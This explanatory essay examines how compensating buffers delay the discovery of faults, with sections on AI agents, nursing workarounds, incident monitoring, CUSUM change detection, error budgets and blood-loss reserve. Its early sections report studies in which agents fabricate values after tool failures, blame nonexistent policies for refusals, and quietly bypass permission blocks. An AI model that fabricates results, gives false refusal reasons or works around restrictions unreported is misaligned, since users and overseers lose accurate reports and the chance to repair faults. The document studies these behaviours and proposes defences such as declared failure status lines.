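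Telling agents to be careful has helped only a little in tests. In the Carnegie Mellon tests, an instruction never to make up data reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7%, but when agents had partial data, fabrication rose from 38% to 40%. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, agents told to check every result detected 59.6% of plausible wrong values, compared with 60.6% without the instruction. An agent can follow such instructions and still pass on a wrong value if nothing about the data looks suspicious.

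### The effect of an error signal

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, studied a simpler situation in which the only right response is to report the failure. Each of their 1,024 test items asks for an exact value from a fictional internal system, such as the balance of a bank account. The software forces the model to call a tool, which always returns an unusable reply. The main analysis covers 688 items and excludes the other 336 because the requested value lay outside the tool's stated purpose, so the model could truthfully refuse on those grounds.

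The study counts a response as dishonest if it presents a value without a warning, or if it withholds the value but blames a restriction that does not exist. Given a typical business prompt that told it to base its answer on the tool's reply, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave dishonest responses to 14.10% of the 688 items, nearly all of them fabrications.

| Reply from the tool | Signalled as an error? | Dishonest responses |
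|---|---|---|
| Value replaced by a redaction mark | No | 45.3% |
| Corrupted value | No | 23.3% |
| Outdated data | No | 18.6% |
| Required field missing | No | 14.0% |
| Empty result | No | 8.1% |
| Reply cut off before the value | No | 3.5% |
| Server error | Yes | 0% |
| Timeout | Yes | 0% |

Truncated data caused few fabrications here but was the worst fault in the Carnegie Mellon tests. The difference probably depends on what data remained. A bank reply cut off before the balance gives the agent no figure to report, but half a sales table still adds up to a plausible total.

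Users may easily spot some of the dishonest responses. Sethi and colleagues count it as a fabrication when a model repeats a string of corrupted characters as the account balance, but few users would believe that balance. Such responses could account for part of the high rates for redacted and corrupted values.

The rate of zero for signalled errors may not hold for longer tasks. In the Carnegie Mellon tests, agents fabricated in 6% to 15% of runs with explicit errors such as a locked database or denied permission. Those tasks had more steps and other data sources, which gave agents more opportunities to go wrong after the error. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* also found that agents handled explicit errors better than plausible wrong values. They treated 91.3% of explicit errors as a problem but missed 41% of the wrong values. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the call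 had succeeded, so they probably flagged some of the wrong values by chance.

#### A line that declares the failure

Sethi and colleagues checked the standard prompts of nine widely used agent frameworks and found that none included instructions for handling a failed tool. They then added a short instruction to their own prompt that required the model to write a line with "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering, and to choose FAILED if the tool had returned no usable value.

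The status line reduced dishonest responses from 14.10% to 0.87% (97 items to 6). Instructions to check the reply were less effective when they gave the model no way to declare failure, with rates of 4.51% and 6.54%. The researchers concluded that the model needs an explicit alternative to answering. Adding the status line to the standard prompts of three frameworks also reduced dishonest responses, though by less. With LlamaIndex's prompt, for example, the rate fell from 13.41% to 3.56%.

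Other software can also read the line. The model's answer was honest more than 99% of the time when it declared FAILED, but it fabricated in almost half of the responses where it left out the line, so a monitor can treat a missing line as a warning.

The test's main weakness is that it included only unusable replies. A model that always wrote FAILED would get a perfect score, so the result does not measure how often the instruction would make a model reject good data. Sethi and colleagues also tested the status line mainly on one model. The line depends on the model's own judgement, so an agent that has treated half a sales table as complete would probably write OK.

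#### False reasons for a refusal

An agent can delay repair by giving a false reason for a failure, even if it gives no wrong value. If it tells the user that company policy forbids access to account balances, the user has no reason to report a broken tool. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) tested four models with empty or malformed replies that the tool had marked as successful. Such false refusals rose from 0.25% to 3.95% of responses when the prompt included standard language about privacy and data security. Fabrication was much more common, at 56.6%, but its rate was 13.95% in the main test by Sethi and colleagues, so these figures depend heavily on the models, tools and prompts.

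### How an error reaches the model

An agent can take the wrong action even when it is told about an error. Woo and colleagues tested this with 13 open models and three kinds of error. The agent should repeat the call after a temporary failure, correct the call if it contained a mistake, and stop and tell the user if the tool refuses access. In the first study, five of the six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases when the software left a temporary error in the tool's reply without comment.

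Adding a sentence of guidance, such as "This is a temporary failure", improved the next action in five of the six models. So did moving the error into a separate note from the software. But without the guidance, moving the error made two models less likely to stop when they should.

The position of the note can greatly affect whether a model stops after an unrecoverable error. When the software deleted the failed call from the conversation and attached the note to the user's original request, Llama-3.3-70B stopped in only 2% of cases, compared with 95% in the unaltered conversation. When the software kept the failed call and put the same note in a new message after it, the model stopped every time. Averaged over all models, deleting the call made little difference as long as the note came in a new message.

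Woo and colleagues built the version with the new message into the software that runs the model. This raised success after explicit errors by 10 to 14 points on ToolMaze, a set of test tasks with tool failures, but had no measurable effect on the tasks from *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*. One reason may be that the software had to infer the kind of error from its wording, and on ToolMaze it gave the right guidance only 29.8% of the time. A comparison system that was given the exact kind of fault did 17 to 19 points better. Tool developers could supply that information by stating in each error whether a retry is likely to help. They should also state whether a retry is safe, because a payment that timed out may have gone through anyway.

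Message delivery can also determine whether anyone learns of a fault. In a small test, a coding agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access. With the new messages, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without them, it wrote a results file that could only contain invented data in two of six runs with one model and three of six with another.

### What better models can change

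Most of these experiments used models well behind the best available in late 2026, so the exact rates may be out of date. Progress is most likely where the reply itself contains evidence of the fault. Liu and colleagues tested 17 models on tasks where a necessary tool failed and the agent should have refused or asked the user what to do. On the tasks that each model could do with a working tool, GPT-4o responded correctly in 81.0% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 92.9% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 96.2%. But Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 60.3%, despite having the best overall score in the study.

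Being more capable helps an agent much less when the faulty reply looks normal. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) asked agents how many records in a catalogue met two or three conditions. In one kind of fault, the catalogue ignored a condition and returned a count that was too high, with no error and no list of records to check. Three GPT-5.6 models gave wrong counts in 59.0% to 89.4% of runs with such unsignalled faults. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate, although it was the most accurate of the three when the catalogue worked.

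An agent can sometimes detect a faulty catalogue by running extra queries. If a question asks how many records meet two conditions, the agent can add that count to the count of records that meet the first condition but not the second, then check the total against the catalogue's count of all records that meet the first. When the prompt told GPT-5.6 Sol to run such a check, it gave wrong counts in only 2.5% of the runs with a faulty catalogue. But its accuracy with a working catalogue fell from 98.6% to 29.2%, apparently because it refused to answer most questions. Future models may use such checks more sensibly, but even a much better model cannot detect a tool's wrong answers if they are consistent with each other and it has no other source.

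Better models may also hide more faults, because they find more workarounds. By the 1/h formula, the first honest failure in the Carnegie Mellon tests would come after about 1.8 tasks with Llama-3.1-8B, but only after 5.5 with Claude Haiku. In most of those tests, the software prevented agents from changing file permissions. When the researchers removed this block, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers after a denied permission rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from zero to 4.2%. DeepSeek-V4's gain is a large improvement for the user, but in a real company, someone may have restricted the file on purpose or may need to find out why its permissions were wrong. That person would learn of the change only if the agent reported it accurately or someone checked the logs.

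## What late discovery does to repair and learning

A long detection delay makes a repair more expensive, because the fault does more damage in the meantime and its cause becomes harder to trace. It also makes a repair less likely, because the people who could do it get no signal that anything is wrong. Until the fault is found, the reserve that hides it looks like spare capacity, so managers may cut it or use it for something else.

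### More damage and an older trail

If a fault does the same amount of damage every hour, the total damage grows in proportion to the delay. It grows faster if other work depends on the faulty results. *Agents and the Hidden Cost of Making Things Easier* (2026), an essay on AI agents, describes how a spreadsheet used to process COVID-19 test results in the UK reached its maximum number of rows. New results dropped out of the count, nobody noticed right away, and officials kept making national decisions with incomplete data. Adding the missing results later would correct the count but would not change the decisions already made.

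Xing and Lin warn in *Looking Forward* (2025) that a small mistake early in an AI agent's task can compound through the later steps without the user knowing, though they offer no measurements. If an agent totals only half of a sales table, the figure may go into a forecast and then a stock order before anyone checks it.

The number of possible causes also grows with the delay. Suppose a software team makes 20 changes a day and one of them causes a fault. If the team finds the fault the same day, it has at most 20 changes to examine. After 15 working days it has 300. If the team has kept old versions that it can run, and can recognise the fault in each, it can test the middle version, rule out half the changes and repeat. This finds the cause among 300 changes in about nine tests. But a buffer makes the fault hard to recognise, because a version with the fault may still produce normal output.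 Hospitals and factories can't use this method because they have no old versions to run.

Delay can also rule out the quickest repair. *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, 2022) studied 152 serious incidents at Microsoft Teams. According to Satarin's (2023) talk summarising the study, engineers most often ended an incident by rolling back a change (22.4% of cases), which was significantly faster than correcting code or settings by hand. A change made yesterday is usually easy to roll back, but after three weeks other changes may depend on it.

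In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) point out that people tend to look for a cause close to its effect in time and place. A manager who sees one machine operator produce many defects is likely to blame the operator, although the cause may be poor maintenance or training months earlier.

In the same paper, a manager at an electronics plant says supervisors kept large stocks because production was so unpredictable. As a result, a defect might go unnoticed until bad parts had piled up. By then, the line was so far behind schedule that nobody had time to find the cause.

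### Workarounds that nobody reports

In hospitals, nurses often act as the buffer. In *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) recorded 194 failures during 239 hours of observing 26 nurses at nine hospitals. Twenty-eight were errors, such as a nurse forgetting a patient's medication, and 166 were what they call problems, meaning that something a nurse needed was missing or something was in the way. Nurses ran into a problem about once every hour and a half.

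The nurses dealt with 93% of the problems by doing only what it took to continue caring for the patient. They did not tell anyone who could have prevented a repeat, or look into the cause themselves. For the other 7%, they did something that might have led to a repair. Tucker and Edmondson included even simply drawing attention to the problem in this group.

If a nurse has a 7% chance of reporting each occurrence of a recurring problem, the first report comes at about the 14th occurrence on average, which is more than three months for a weekly problem. The delay for a particular problem could be very different, since nurses may report some kinds immediately and never report others.

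For example, a nurse on a night shift ran out of clean linen and took several sets from another unit, including some for her colleagues. Her patients got clean beds, but whoever supplied the linen did not learn of the shortage, and the other unit now had less. The Harvard Gazette's *When problem-solving is a problem* (2002) gives another example from the same research, in which nurses repeatedly searched the nursery for security tags that had fallen off newborns' ankles.

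A successful workaround reduces the incentive to seek a repair, most directly by removing the immediate obstacle. Once the nurse has linen, reporting the problem would take her time now and mostly benefit other nurses later. Nurses are short of time partly because of workarounds, which took up an average of 33 minutes of every eight-hour shift. Coping alone is also rewarding, and in interviews seven of nine nurses said they felt gratified when they found a way around an obstacle.

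Reporting a problem carries a risk because asking for help can look like incompetence. Of the nurses interviewed, 70% believed their manager expected them to handle daily disruptions themselves. When they did need help, they usually turned to someone they were close to instead of the person best placed to correct the cause.

One oncology nurse did make the extra call when an inexperienced colleague from intensive care left a special bed on her unit. Instead of just returning the bed, she explained the mistake to the colleague's manager, beginning with "I don't want to get anyone in trouble". Most of the nurses fixed problems without reporting them, much as the Sriwijaya crews corrected the thrust levers without entering the event in the maintenance log.

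Tucker and Edmondson mostly chose hospitals with a reputation for excellent nursing, so careless staff are an unlikely explanation. But we can't tell from the sample how often nurses elsewhere report problems, and one small hospital accounts for a third of the observation time. A quick fix is the right response when a patient is waiting, but the nurse could still report the problem afterwards to someone with the time and authority to act on it. Tucker and Edmondson estimate that the workarounds cost a 200-bed hospital $256,000 a year in nursing time.

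### Why prevention earns little credit

Managers often put off working on a process even when they know it needs attention. Repenning and Sterman carried out more than a dozen case studies in industries from semiconductors to oil, and explain this behaviour with four feedback loops. They start with the *capability* of a process, or how much it produces per hour of work. Capability rises, after a delay, with the time people spend on maintenance and improvement, and it declines if they stop.

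A manager whose team misses its target can ask for more hours of production, which raises output at once and closes the gap (the "work harder" loop). The manager can instead give people time to improve the process ("work smarter"). These gains last longer, but they take months or years to appear and sometimes never do.

When people can't work any more hours, they take time from maintenance, training and documentation. This "shortcuts" loop also closes the gap quickly, but capability then starts to decline. The "reinvestment" loop amplifies the decline, because a worse process leaves less time for improvement and the team has to take still more shortcuts. The same loop amplifies gains when a better process frees time for further improvement.

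Suppose a team works 40 hours a week, spends 4 of them on maintenance and makes one unit in each of the other 36. If it stops doing maintenance, its output per hour falls by 1% a week. It makes 40 units in the first week, and its weekly output stays above 36 for 11 weeks. A review after 13 weeks would show that total output had risen by almost 5%, although the team would by then be making fewer units a week than before. Total output would not fall below what it would have been with maintenance until week 23. To reverse the decline, the team would have to give up four hours of production a week when it is already missing its target.

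Repenning and Sterman use the term "grace period" for the time before the decline becomes visible. During this period, the team is wearing out its machines, whose condition is a reserve that the output figures do not show.

Managers can draw the wrong lesson from the early gain. In one of the paper's examples, a manager who needs six more productive hours per person each week puts pressure on the staff. Each person gains two hours by taking fewer breaks and four by cutting training and process improvement. The manager sees only the six hours, concludes that the staff had been slacking, and overestimates by a factor of three how much the pressure increased their effort.

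Staff who fear blame also hide their problems. Engineers at one company called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone overstated their progress, hoping that someone else's defects would be discovered first. The defects surfaced late as a result, when correcting them cost more and delayed the launch.

When maintenance prevents a breakdown, output stays the same and nobody can prove that the breakdown would have happened, but rescuing a failing project is a visible achievement. Repenning and Sterman write that most organisations reward such rescues over the work that would make them unnecessary. Repenning and Sterman also expect the rescuers to rise into senior management and favour people like themselves.

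A reserve that has prevented failures is easy to cut for the same reason. Many of the companies cut staff or raised targets soon after an improvement programme showed results, which removed the time that had made those results possible. The nursing units in Tucker and Edmondson's study had no slack in their staffing, so the nurses made up for it with unpaid work. Nine out of ten of those observed for a whole shift stayed on afterwards, for 45 minutes on average. A staffing budget does not show this time, so a unit can seem to have enough nurses until they burn out or leave, which is a slow form of decompensation. Computing services run a similar risk when nobody replaces faulty machines because the remaining ones still give correct results.

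The case studies and simulations show how an organisation can get into this trap, but not how many organisations are in it. Some spare capacity is unnecessary, but a manager can't tell from normal output whether a reserve is idle or absorbing a fault.

### Human skill as a reserve

If an automatic system normally does part of a person's work, the person's own skill matters only when the system fails or is absent, so it can decline for a long time without affecting results. Bainbridge made this point about plant operators, and Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for the effect in doctors.

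In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

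Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after this change. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Before AI, unassisted | After AI, unassisted | After AI, with AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
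| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

The unassisted rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patient differences, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so something else that changed that winter could explain the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and the later patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. The rate with AI was also lower than the original unassisted rate, although this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. The AI may have made up for only part of a loss of skill,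 or the patients may have changed.

The fall was also uneven. It was largest at the centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, which could be regression to the mean, where unusually high figures tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The rate fell by 15.1 points among the five female doctors and by 2.9 among the 14 male doctors, a difference that could be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, suggests seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

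Later evidence is mostly reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it. The odds of finding one were 7% lower afterwards, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher, so a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely in this group, at least for polyps of that size.

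Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline in detection without AI over three years at a centre where half the examination units had AI. However, the doctors may have improved with experience in that time, which could have offset a loss.

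In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that a shift in doctors' attention is not harmful in itself. With AI pointing out growths, doctors might spend more time exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They think the shift becomes unsafe if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend tracking performance with and without AI separately. A hospital that used AI for every examination would have no record of how well its doctors perform without it.

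### How online services discover incidents

Large online services keep detailed incident records, which show how often monitoring fails and why. In the Microsoft Teams study, monitoring worked in about half of the 152 incidents.

| Outcome of monitoring | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Did not fail | 52.0% |
| Failed because of a bug in the monitor | 10.5% |
| Failed because there was no monitor | 8.6% |
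| Failed because the service did not collect the necessary data | 8.6% |
| Could not have detected the fault | 4.6% |
| Failed because the effect was external | 4.0% |
| Unclear | 11.8% |

Incidents caused by code bugs or by failures in other services that Teams depended on took significantly longer to detect than incidents with other causes. Code bugs caused 70% of the incidents that had no monitor. Failed dependencies caused 42% of the incidents that monitoring could not have detected, or about three of only seven. The study covered only serious incidents and excluded about 35% of those because their reports were incomplete.

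*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services with those in its other cloud services, using records from June 2020 to February 2024. People reported 38.3% of the AI incidents and 13.7% of the others, and monitors detected the rest. These figures combine reports from engineers and customers, so they do not show how often customers were the first to report an incident. Monitors on the AI services also had a higher false alarm rate, 11.0% compared with 3.8%.

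The AI services were newer, which explains part of the difference. Nearly half were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of their monitors from other kinds of service. Some AI faults are also harder to monitor. In 14.5% of the serious AI incidents, the service returned a result and reported no error, but the content was poor or a content filter had malfunctioned. Users often had to report these failures.

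Incidents that people reported also took longer to resolve than those that monitors reported. Engineers passed 14.3% of them to another team, compared with 9.3% of monitor-reported incidents. A monitor's alert often names the failing service and links to a troubleshooting guide, which saves time regardless of when the alert arrives. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the extra time came from late detection.

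A 2026 survey of more than 1,000 IT professionals suggests that customers discover almost 40% of incidents before engineers do. Srivastava, in *State of Production Reliability Report*, writes that 78% of the respondents' organisations had had at least one incident with no alert. Survey responses are weaker evidence than incident records, and NeuBird, which published the survey, sells tools for handling incidents.

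None of these studies measures how often a buffer delayed discovery. No Teams category is specific to faults hidden by automatic recovery, so such faults could fall under several of them. Chen and colleagues report that 19.7% of the serious AI incidents ended without intervention, for example through retries, but these incidents were visible enough to be recorded. A fault that retries absorb completely may never be recorded. Chen and colleagues also describe how code can suppress an error when a faulty model is installed, so that the model stays in place and keeps answering requests, but they do not count such cases separately. The experiments with AI agents measure how often an agent conceals a failed step in a test, but not how long such faults stay hidden in real use.

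To measure how much of the delay a buffer caused, investigators need to know when the fault began, when the output first suffered and when someone responsible found out. Incident records that begin when customers first notice a problem leave out the time the buffer hid it. In the Air Transat accident, investigators could calculate how much of the delay the fuel transfer caused because they could reconstruct the leak minute by minute. An online service could do the same for its own incidents if its logs go back to the start of the fault.

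## Measuring compensation and remaining reserve

Investigators can work out when a hidden fault began only if someone recorded a quantity that the buffer had not corrected. The same quantity can reveal the fault while the buffer is still hiding it. Monitoring should therefore measure both before and after the buffer acts. For example, a service that retries requests should count failed first attempts as well as requests that fail for users.

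### What to measure for each buffer

| Buffer | Quantity that moves first | What still looks normal | Harmless reasons for a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue or stock | Waiting time, or age of the oldest item | Throughput and error rate | A short burst of work |
| Controller | Control input | The controlled quantity | Higher demand |
| Retries | Share of first attempts that fail | Share of requests that fail for users | A momentary loss of connection |
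| Fallback | Share of results that come from the fallback | The results | Planned work on the main source |
| Spare components | Spares left, and how fast they are going | The service | Planned replacement |
| Cache | Total traffic compared with what the database could carry alone | Response time and database load | A seasonal peak |
| Workarounds by people or AI agents | Interventions per task | The finished work | Better reporting |

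Operators still need to measure after the buffer to see whether it is working. The share of first attempts that fail is not enough to tell whether retries are absorbing the failures or only adding load.

The failure rate of first attempts is a better measure of how widespread a fault is than the failure rate of all attempts. Suppose a service makes up to four attempts per request, and 10% of requests always fail while the rest succeed on the first attempt. Each failing request then adds four failed attempts, so 31% of all attempts fail, about three times the share of requests affected.

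Where workarounds go unreported, a hospital could instead count something that they use up, such as unpaid overtime or linen borrowed from other units.

### How the place of measurement affects the delay

All these quantities also vary by chance, so a monitor has to distinguish a lasting change from an unlucky run. A standard method is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give the rule as

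W = max(0, previous W + ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x))).

Here x is the latest sample, and f₀(x) and f₁(x) are its probabilities (or probability densities) in normal operation and after the fault. The logarithm is a score, positive if the sample fits the fault better and negative if it fits normal operation better. W is the running total of these scores, and the monitor raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold. The total never drops below zero, so a long healthy period does not make a later fault harder to detect.

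Suppose 1% of first attempts fail normally and 5% fail after a fault. A failed attempt is five times as likely with the fault, so it adds ln 5, or 1.61, to the running total. A successful attempt is slightly less likely, so it subtracts 0.04. With a threshold of 9.2, six failures in quick succession set off the alarm.

The average delay is roughly

ln(mean time between false alarms) / information per sample,

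with both times counted in samples. The information per sample is the average score once the fault is present, here 0.041. If the team accepts one false alarm in 10,000 requests, the delay is about 9.2/0.041, or 220 requests.

If each request gets up to four attempts, and each attempt independently has a 5% chance of failing, users see an average of one error per 160,000 requests. At 100 requests a second, a monitor that counts user errors records its first one after an average of 27 minutes, while a monitor that counts failed first attempts records one after about 0.2 seconds.

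When a measurement such as temperature has normally distributed noise, a fault that shifts its average by k standard deviations gives k²/2 of information per sample. A shift of 1 standard deviation gives 0.5, so the alarm takes about 18 samples at the same false alarm rate. If a controller cancels four-fifths of the disturbance, the output shifts by only 0.2 standard deviations, the information falls to 0.02, and the delay rises to about 460 samples. Integral action that cancels the disturbance completely leaves no lasting shift in the output for the monitor to detect.

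The formula becomes exact only as false alarms become extremely rare, and it overstates the delay for weak signals. A better approximation, by the statistician David Siegmund, gives a delay of about 15 samples for the full shift and 217 for the masked one, so the masked fault still takes about 14 times as long to find.

These figures also assume that the engineer has set the monitor for the right size of shift. By the same approximation, a monitor set for a shift of 1 takes about 890 samples to detect a shift of 0.2. Its average score after the fault is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the total tends to fall and only a run of chance fluctuations sets off the alarm. An engineer monitoring the output could easily make this mistake by setting the monitor for the size the fault would have without the controller.

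### Lorden's theorem

Better analysis of the output cannot recover much of the lost time, as Gary Lorden proved in 1971 for a standard version of the problem. According to *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), much of his early work on detecting changes came from collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

Lorden compared all alarm rules with at least a given average time between false alarms, judging each by its worst-case delay, in which the fault starts at the worst moment and after the least helpful series of samples. As false alarms become rarer, the smallest achievable delay approaches the ratio in the formula above, and CUSUM achieves it. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this measure at every false alarm rate. Detecting a masked fault much sooner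 therefore requires measuring something that carries more information.

The theorem assumes that samples are independent, that the change is sudden and permanent, and that the engineer knows how the samples vary before and after it. Real systems often violate all of these assumptions. A pump's output depends on its output a minute earlier, traffic follows the time of day, and leaks grow over time. *Change, dependence, and discovery* describes extensions to dependent samples, for which CUSUM remains close to optimal under certain conditions when false alarms are rare. Engineers can also subtract the expected daily pattern and apply CUSUM to what remains.

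A lower threshold detects a shift sooner but gives more false alarms. Xie and colleagues simulated a shift of 0.1 standard deviations after 500 samples. A threshold of 2 detected it 60 samples later, while a threshold of 1 would have given a false alarm at sample 112. The 60-sample delay was lucky, because by Siegmund's approximation a threshold of 2 would take about 250 samples on average to detect a shift this small. It would also give a false alarm about every 1,000 samples.

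### Forecasting when a reserve will run out

A CUSUM alarm shows that something has changed, but not how soon someone has to act. To find the time remaining, the operator needs to divide the remaining reserve by the rate at which it is shrinking. The alarm should sound while that time still exceeds the repair time by some margin.

Repairing the leaking cooling tank takes 48 hours. If the tank leaks 10 litres an hour, the alarm has to sound while the supply drum still holds at least 480 litres. At 20 litres an hour, the drum has to hold at least 960 litres when the alarm sounds. If the leak exceeds 25 litres an hour, even a full drum of 1,200 litres will run out before the repair is finished, so the alarm should sound at once and the staff need another remedy, such as a second water supply.

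The rate of use is usually harder to measure than the reserve. Suppose each reading of the drum has a random error of about 10 litres. Two readings an hour apart then give the rate with an error of about 14 litres an hour, which is larger than the leak. Readings a day apart reduce the error to 0.6 litres an hour, but they take longer to show that the leak is getting worse.

A forecast that assumes a constant rate is too optimistic when the fault is growing. If the leak starts from nothing and grows by 0.5 litres an hour every hour, the constant-rate forecast of the time left drops to 48 hours at hour 36. The drum will actually be empty 33 hours later, so a 48-hour repair started at hour 36 finishes 15 hours too late. A forecast that includes the growth would set off the alarm at hour 21, when the constant-rate forecast is still 102 hours.

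An average can also be misleading for parts that fail at random. Suppose a service runs seven machines, each of which fails once a year on average, and a new spare takes two weeks to arrive. If the team orders when one spare is left, the next failure is 52 days away on average, but there is a 24% chance that a machine fails and takes the last spare before the new one arrives. If the team orders when two are left, the chance that both are used before the new one arrives is 3%. The team should therefore order when two are left if it considers a 24% risk too high.

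### Error budgets

Operators of online services often apply the same arithmetic to the failures they tolerate. A service level objective, or SLO, might require 99.9% of requests to succeed over 30 days. The other 0.1% is the *error budget*. The *burn rate* is how fast the service uses this budget, relative to the steady rate that would exhaust it in exactly 30 days.

Thirty days are 720 hours, so a system that uses its budget evenly over that period uses 1/720 of it each hour. At 14.4 times that rate, it uses 14.4/720, or 2%, each hour, and the whole budget would last 50 hours.

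Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a handbook chapter for engineers who run online services, recommends these starting points:

| Budget spent | Period | Burn rate | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 14.4 | Page the engineer on duty |
| 5% | 6 hours | 6 | Page the engineer on duty |
| 10% | 3 days | 1 | Open a ticket |

A page interrupts the engineer at any hour, while a ticket records a repair that can wait until the next working day.

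Serious faults set off these alerts sooner. In a total outage, the average error rate over the past hour passes the first threshold after about 52 seconds. If 2% of requests fail, this takes 43 minutes. Google also recommends checking a second, shorter period, such as the last five minutes, so that the alert stops soon after the errors do.

A common alternative is to raise an alert only when errors have persisted for a fixed time. This delays the alert for a total outage as much as for a mild fault, and it can miss intermittent faults. In Google's example, a service fails completely for five minutes out of every ten, but the alert requires ten minutes of continuous errors. The alert never goes off, even though three such failures use up 35% of the month's error budget.

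The recommended values do not suit every service. If a service gets ten requests an hour, a single failure uses 13.9% of its monthly budget and immediately triggers a page. With a target of 90%, even a total outage has a burn rate of only 10, so the alert set at 14.4 can never go off.

Error budgets can also miss failures that retries absorb. If the service counts a request as failed only after four failed attempts, and attempts fail independently, the alert at 14.4 goes off only when 35% of attempts fail, and even the ticket requires 18%. The Google chapter recommends retries for services with little traffic because they reduce the effect of a single failure on users. A service that follows this advice needs a separate limit for first attempts. If 1% normally fail, the team could open a ticket when the three-day average exceeds 2%. At 2%, users would see only about one error in six million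 requests.

### Remaining reserve in blood loss

Medicine provides some of the most detailed comparisons between monitoring an output and monitoring a reserve. When a person bleeds, the heart beats faster and the blood vessels narrow, which keeps blood pressure up. Gabbay, Fein and Drescher (2026) note in *Cardiovascular reserve as an integrative physiological construct* that blood pressure may stay normal until a person has lost more than 30% of their blood. In *Effect of hemorrhage rate on early hemodynamic responses in conscious sheep*, about 45% of the total fall in pressure came during the last tenth of the blood removal.

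The pulse waveform changes earlier. A finger clip can record it by shining light through the skin. Its shape depends partly on how strongly the heart pumps and how narrow the vessels are, so it reflects the body's compensation. Researchers at the US Army Institute of Surgical Research and their partners have developed two algorithms that use the waveform to estimate the remaining reserve, from 100% down to zero. One is the compensatory reserve index, sold in a device by Flashback Technologies, and the other is the newer compensatory reserve measurement.

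Researchers trained both algorithms on data from volunteers who lay with their lower bodies sealed in a chamber. A pump lowered the pressure in the chamber in steps, which drew blood away from the heart and brain much as bleeding does. They stopped the test when the volunteer's blood pressure dropped sharply or symptoms such as tunnel vision appeared. They defined the reserve at any moment as 1 − (current suction)/(suction at that person's limit). Someone whose limit is 80 millimetres of mercury has half their reserve left at 40. The limit is known only at the end of the test, so the algorithms have to estimate the reserve from the waveform.

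#### Volunteers and blood donors

The index can show differences between people that blood pressure does not. Convertino, Grudic and colleagues built the algorithm with data from 100 volunteers and tested it on another 101 (*Estimation of individual-specific progression to impending cardiovascular instability using arterial waveforms*, 2013). Volunteers with low tolerance lasted 16.2 minutes on average, and those with high tolerance lasted 25.9. The index fell to 0.6 after 5.3 minutes in the low-tolerance group and after 7.6 minutes in the high-tolerance group. Changes in heart rate, blood pressure and the volume of blood pumped per heartbeat did not separate the groups.

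At the same reading of 0.6, however, the low-tolerance group had about 11 minutes left and the high-tolerance group about 18. As with the drum, predicting the time left requires knowing the rate of decline as well as the amount of reserve left.

In *Experimental evaluation of a real-time implementation of compensatory reserve measurement*, Ortiz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested the newer algorithm on 20 volunteers while the suction was running. Their rule raised a warning when the reserve fell by 15% within five minutes. They then applied the same rule to heart rate and average blood pressure.

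| Quantity monitored | Average warning before the end of the test |
|---|---|
| Estimated reserve, by trend | 18.3 min |
| Estimated reserve, when below 40% | 6.6 min |
| Heart rate, by trend | 6.5 min |
| Average blood pressure, by trend | 3.7 min |

The trend in the reserve gave almost 15 minutes more warning than the trend in blood pressure. The reserve trend gave no warning for one volunteer, which the researchers counted as zero minutes. They chose the 15% rule after looking at some of the data, so it may work less well for other people. The rule may also suit the reserve better than the other quantities, because heart rate and blood pressure do not run from 100% to zero. A fairer comparison would give each quantity its own threshold, set to produce the same number of false alarms.

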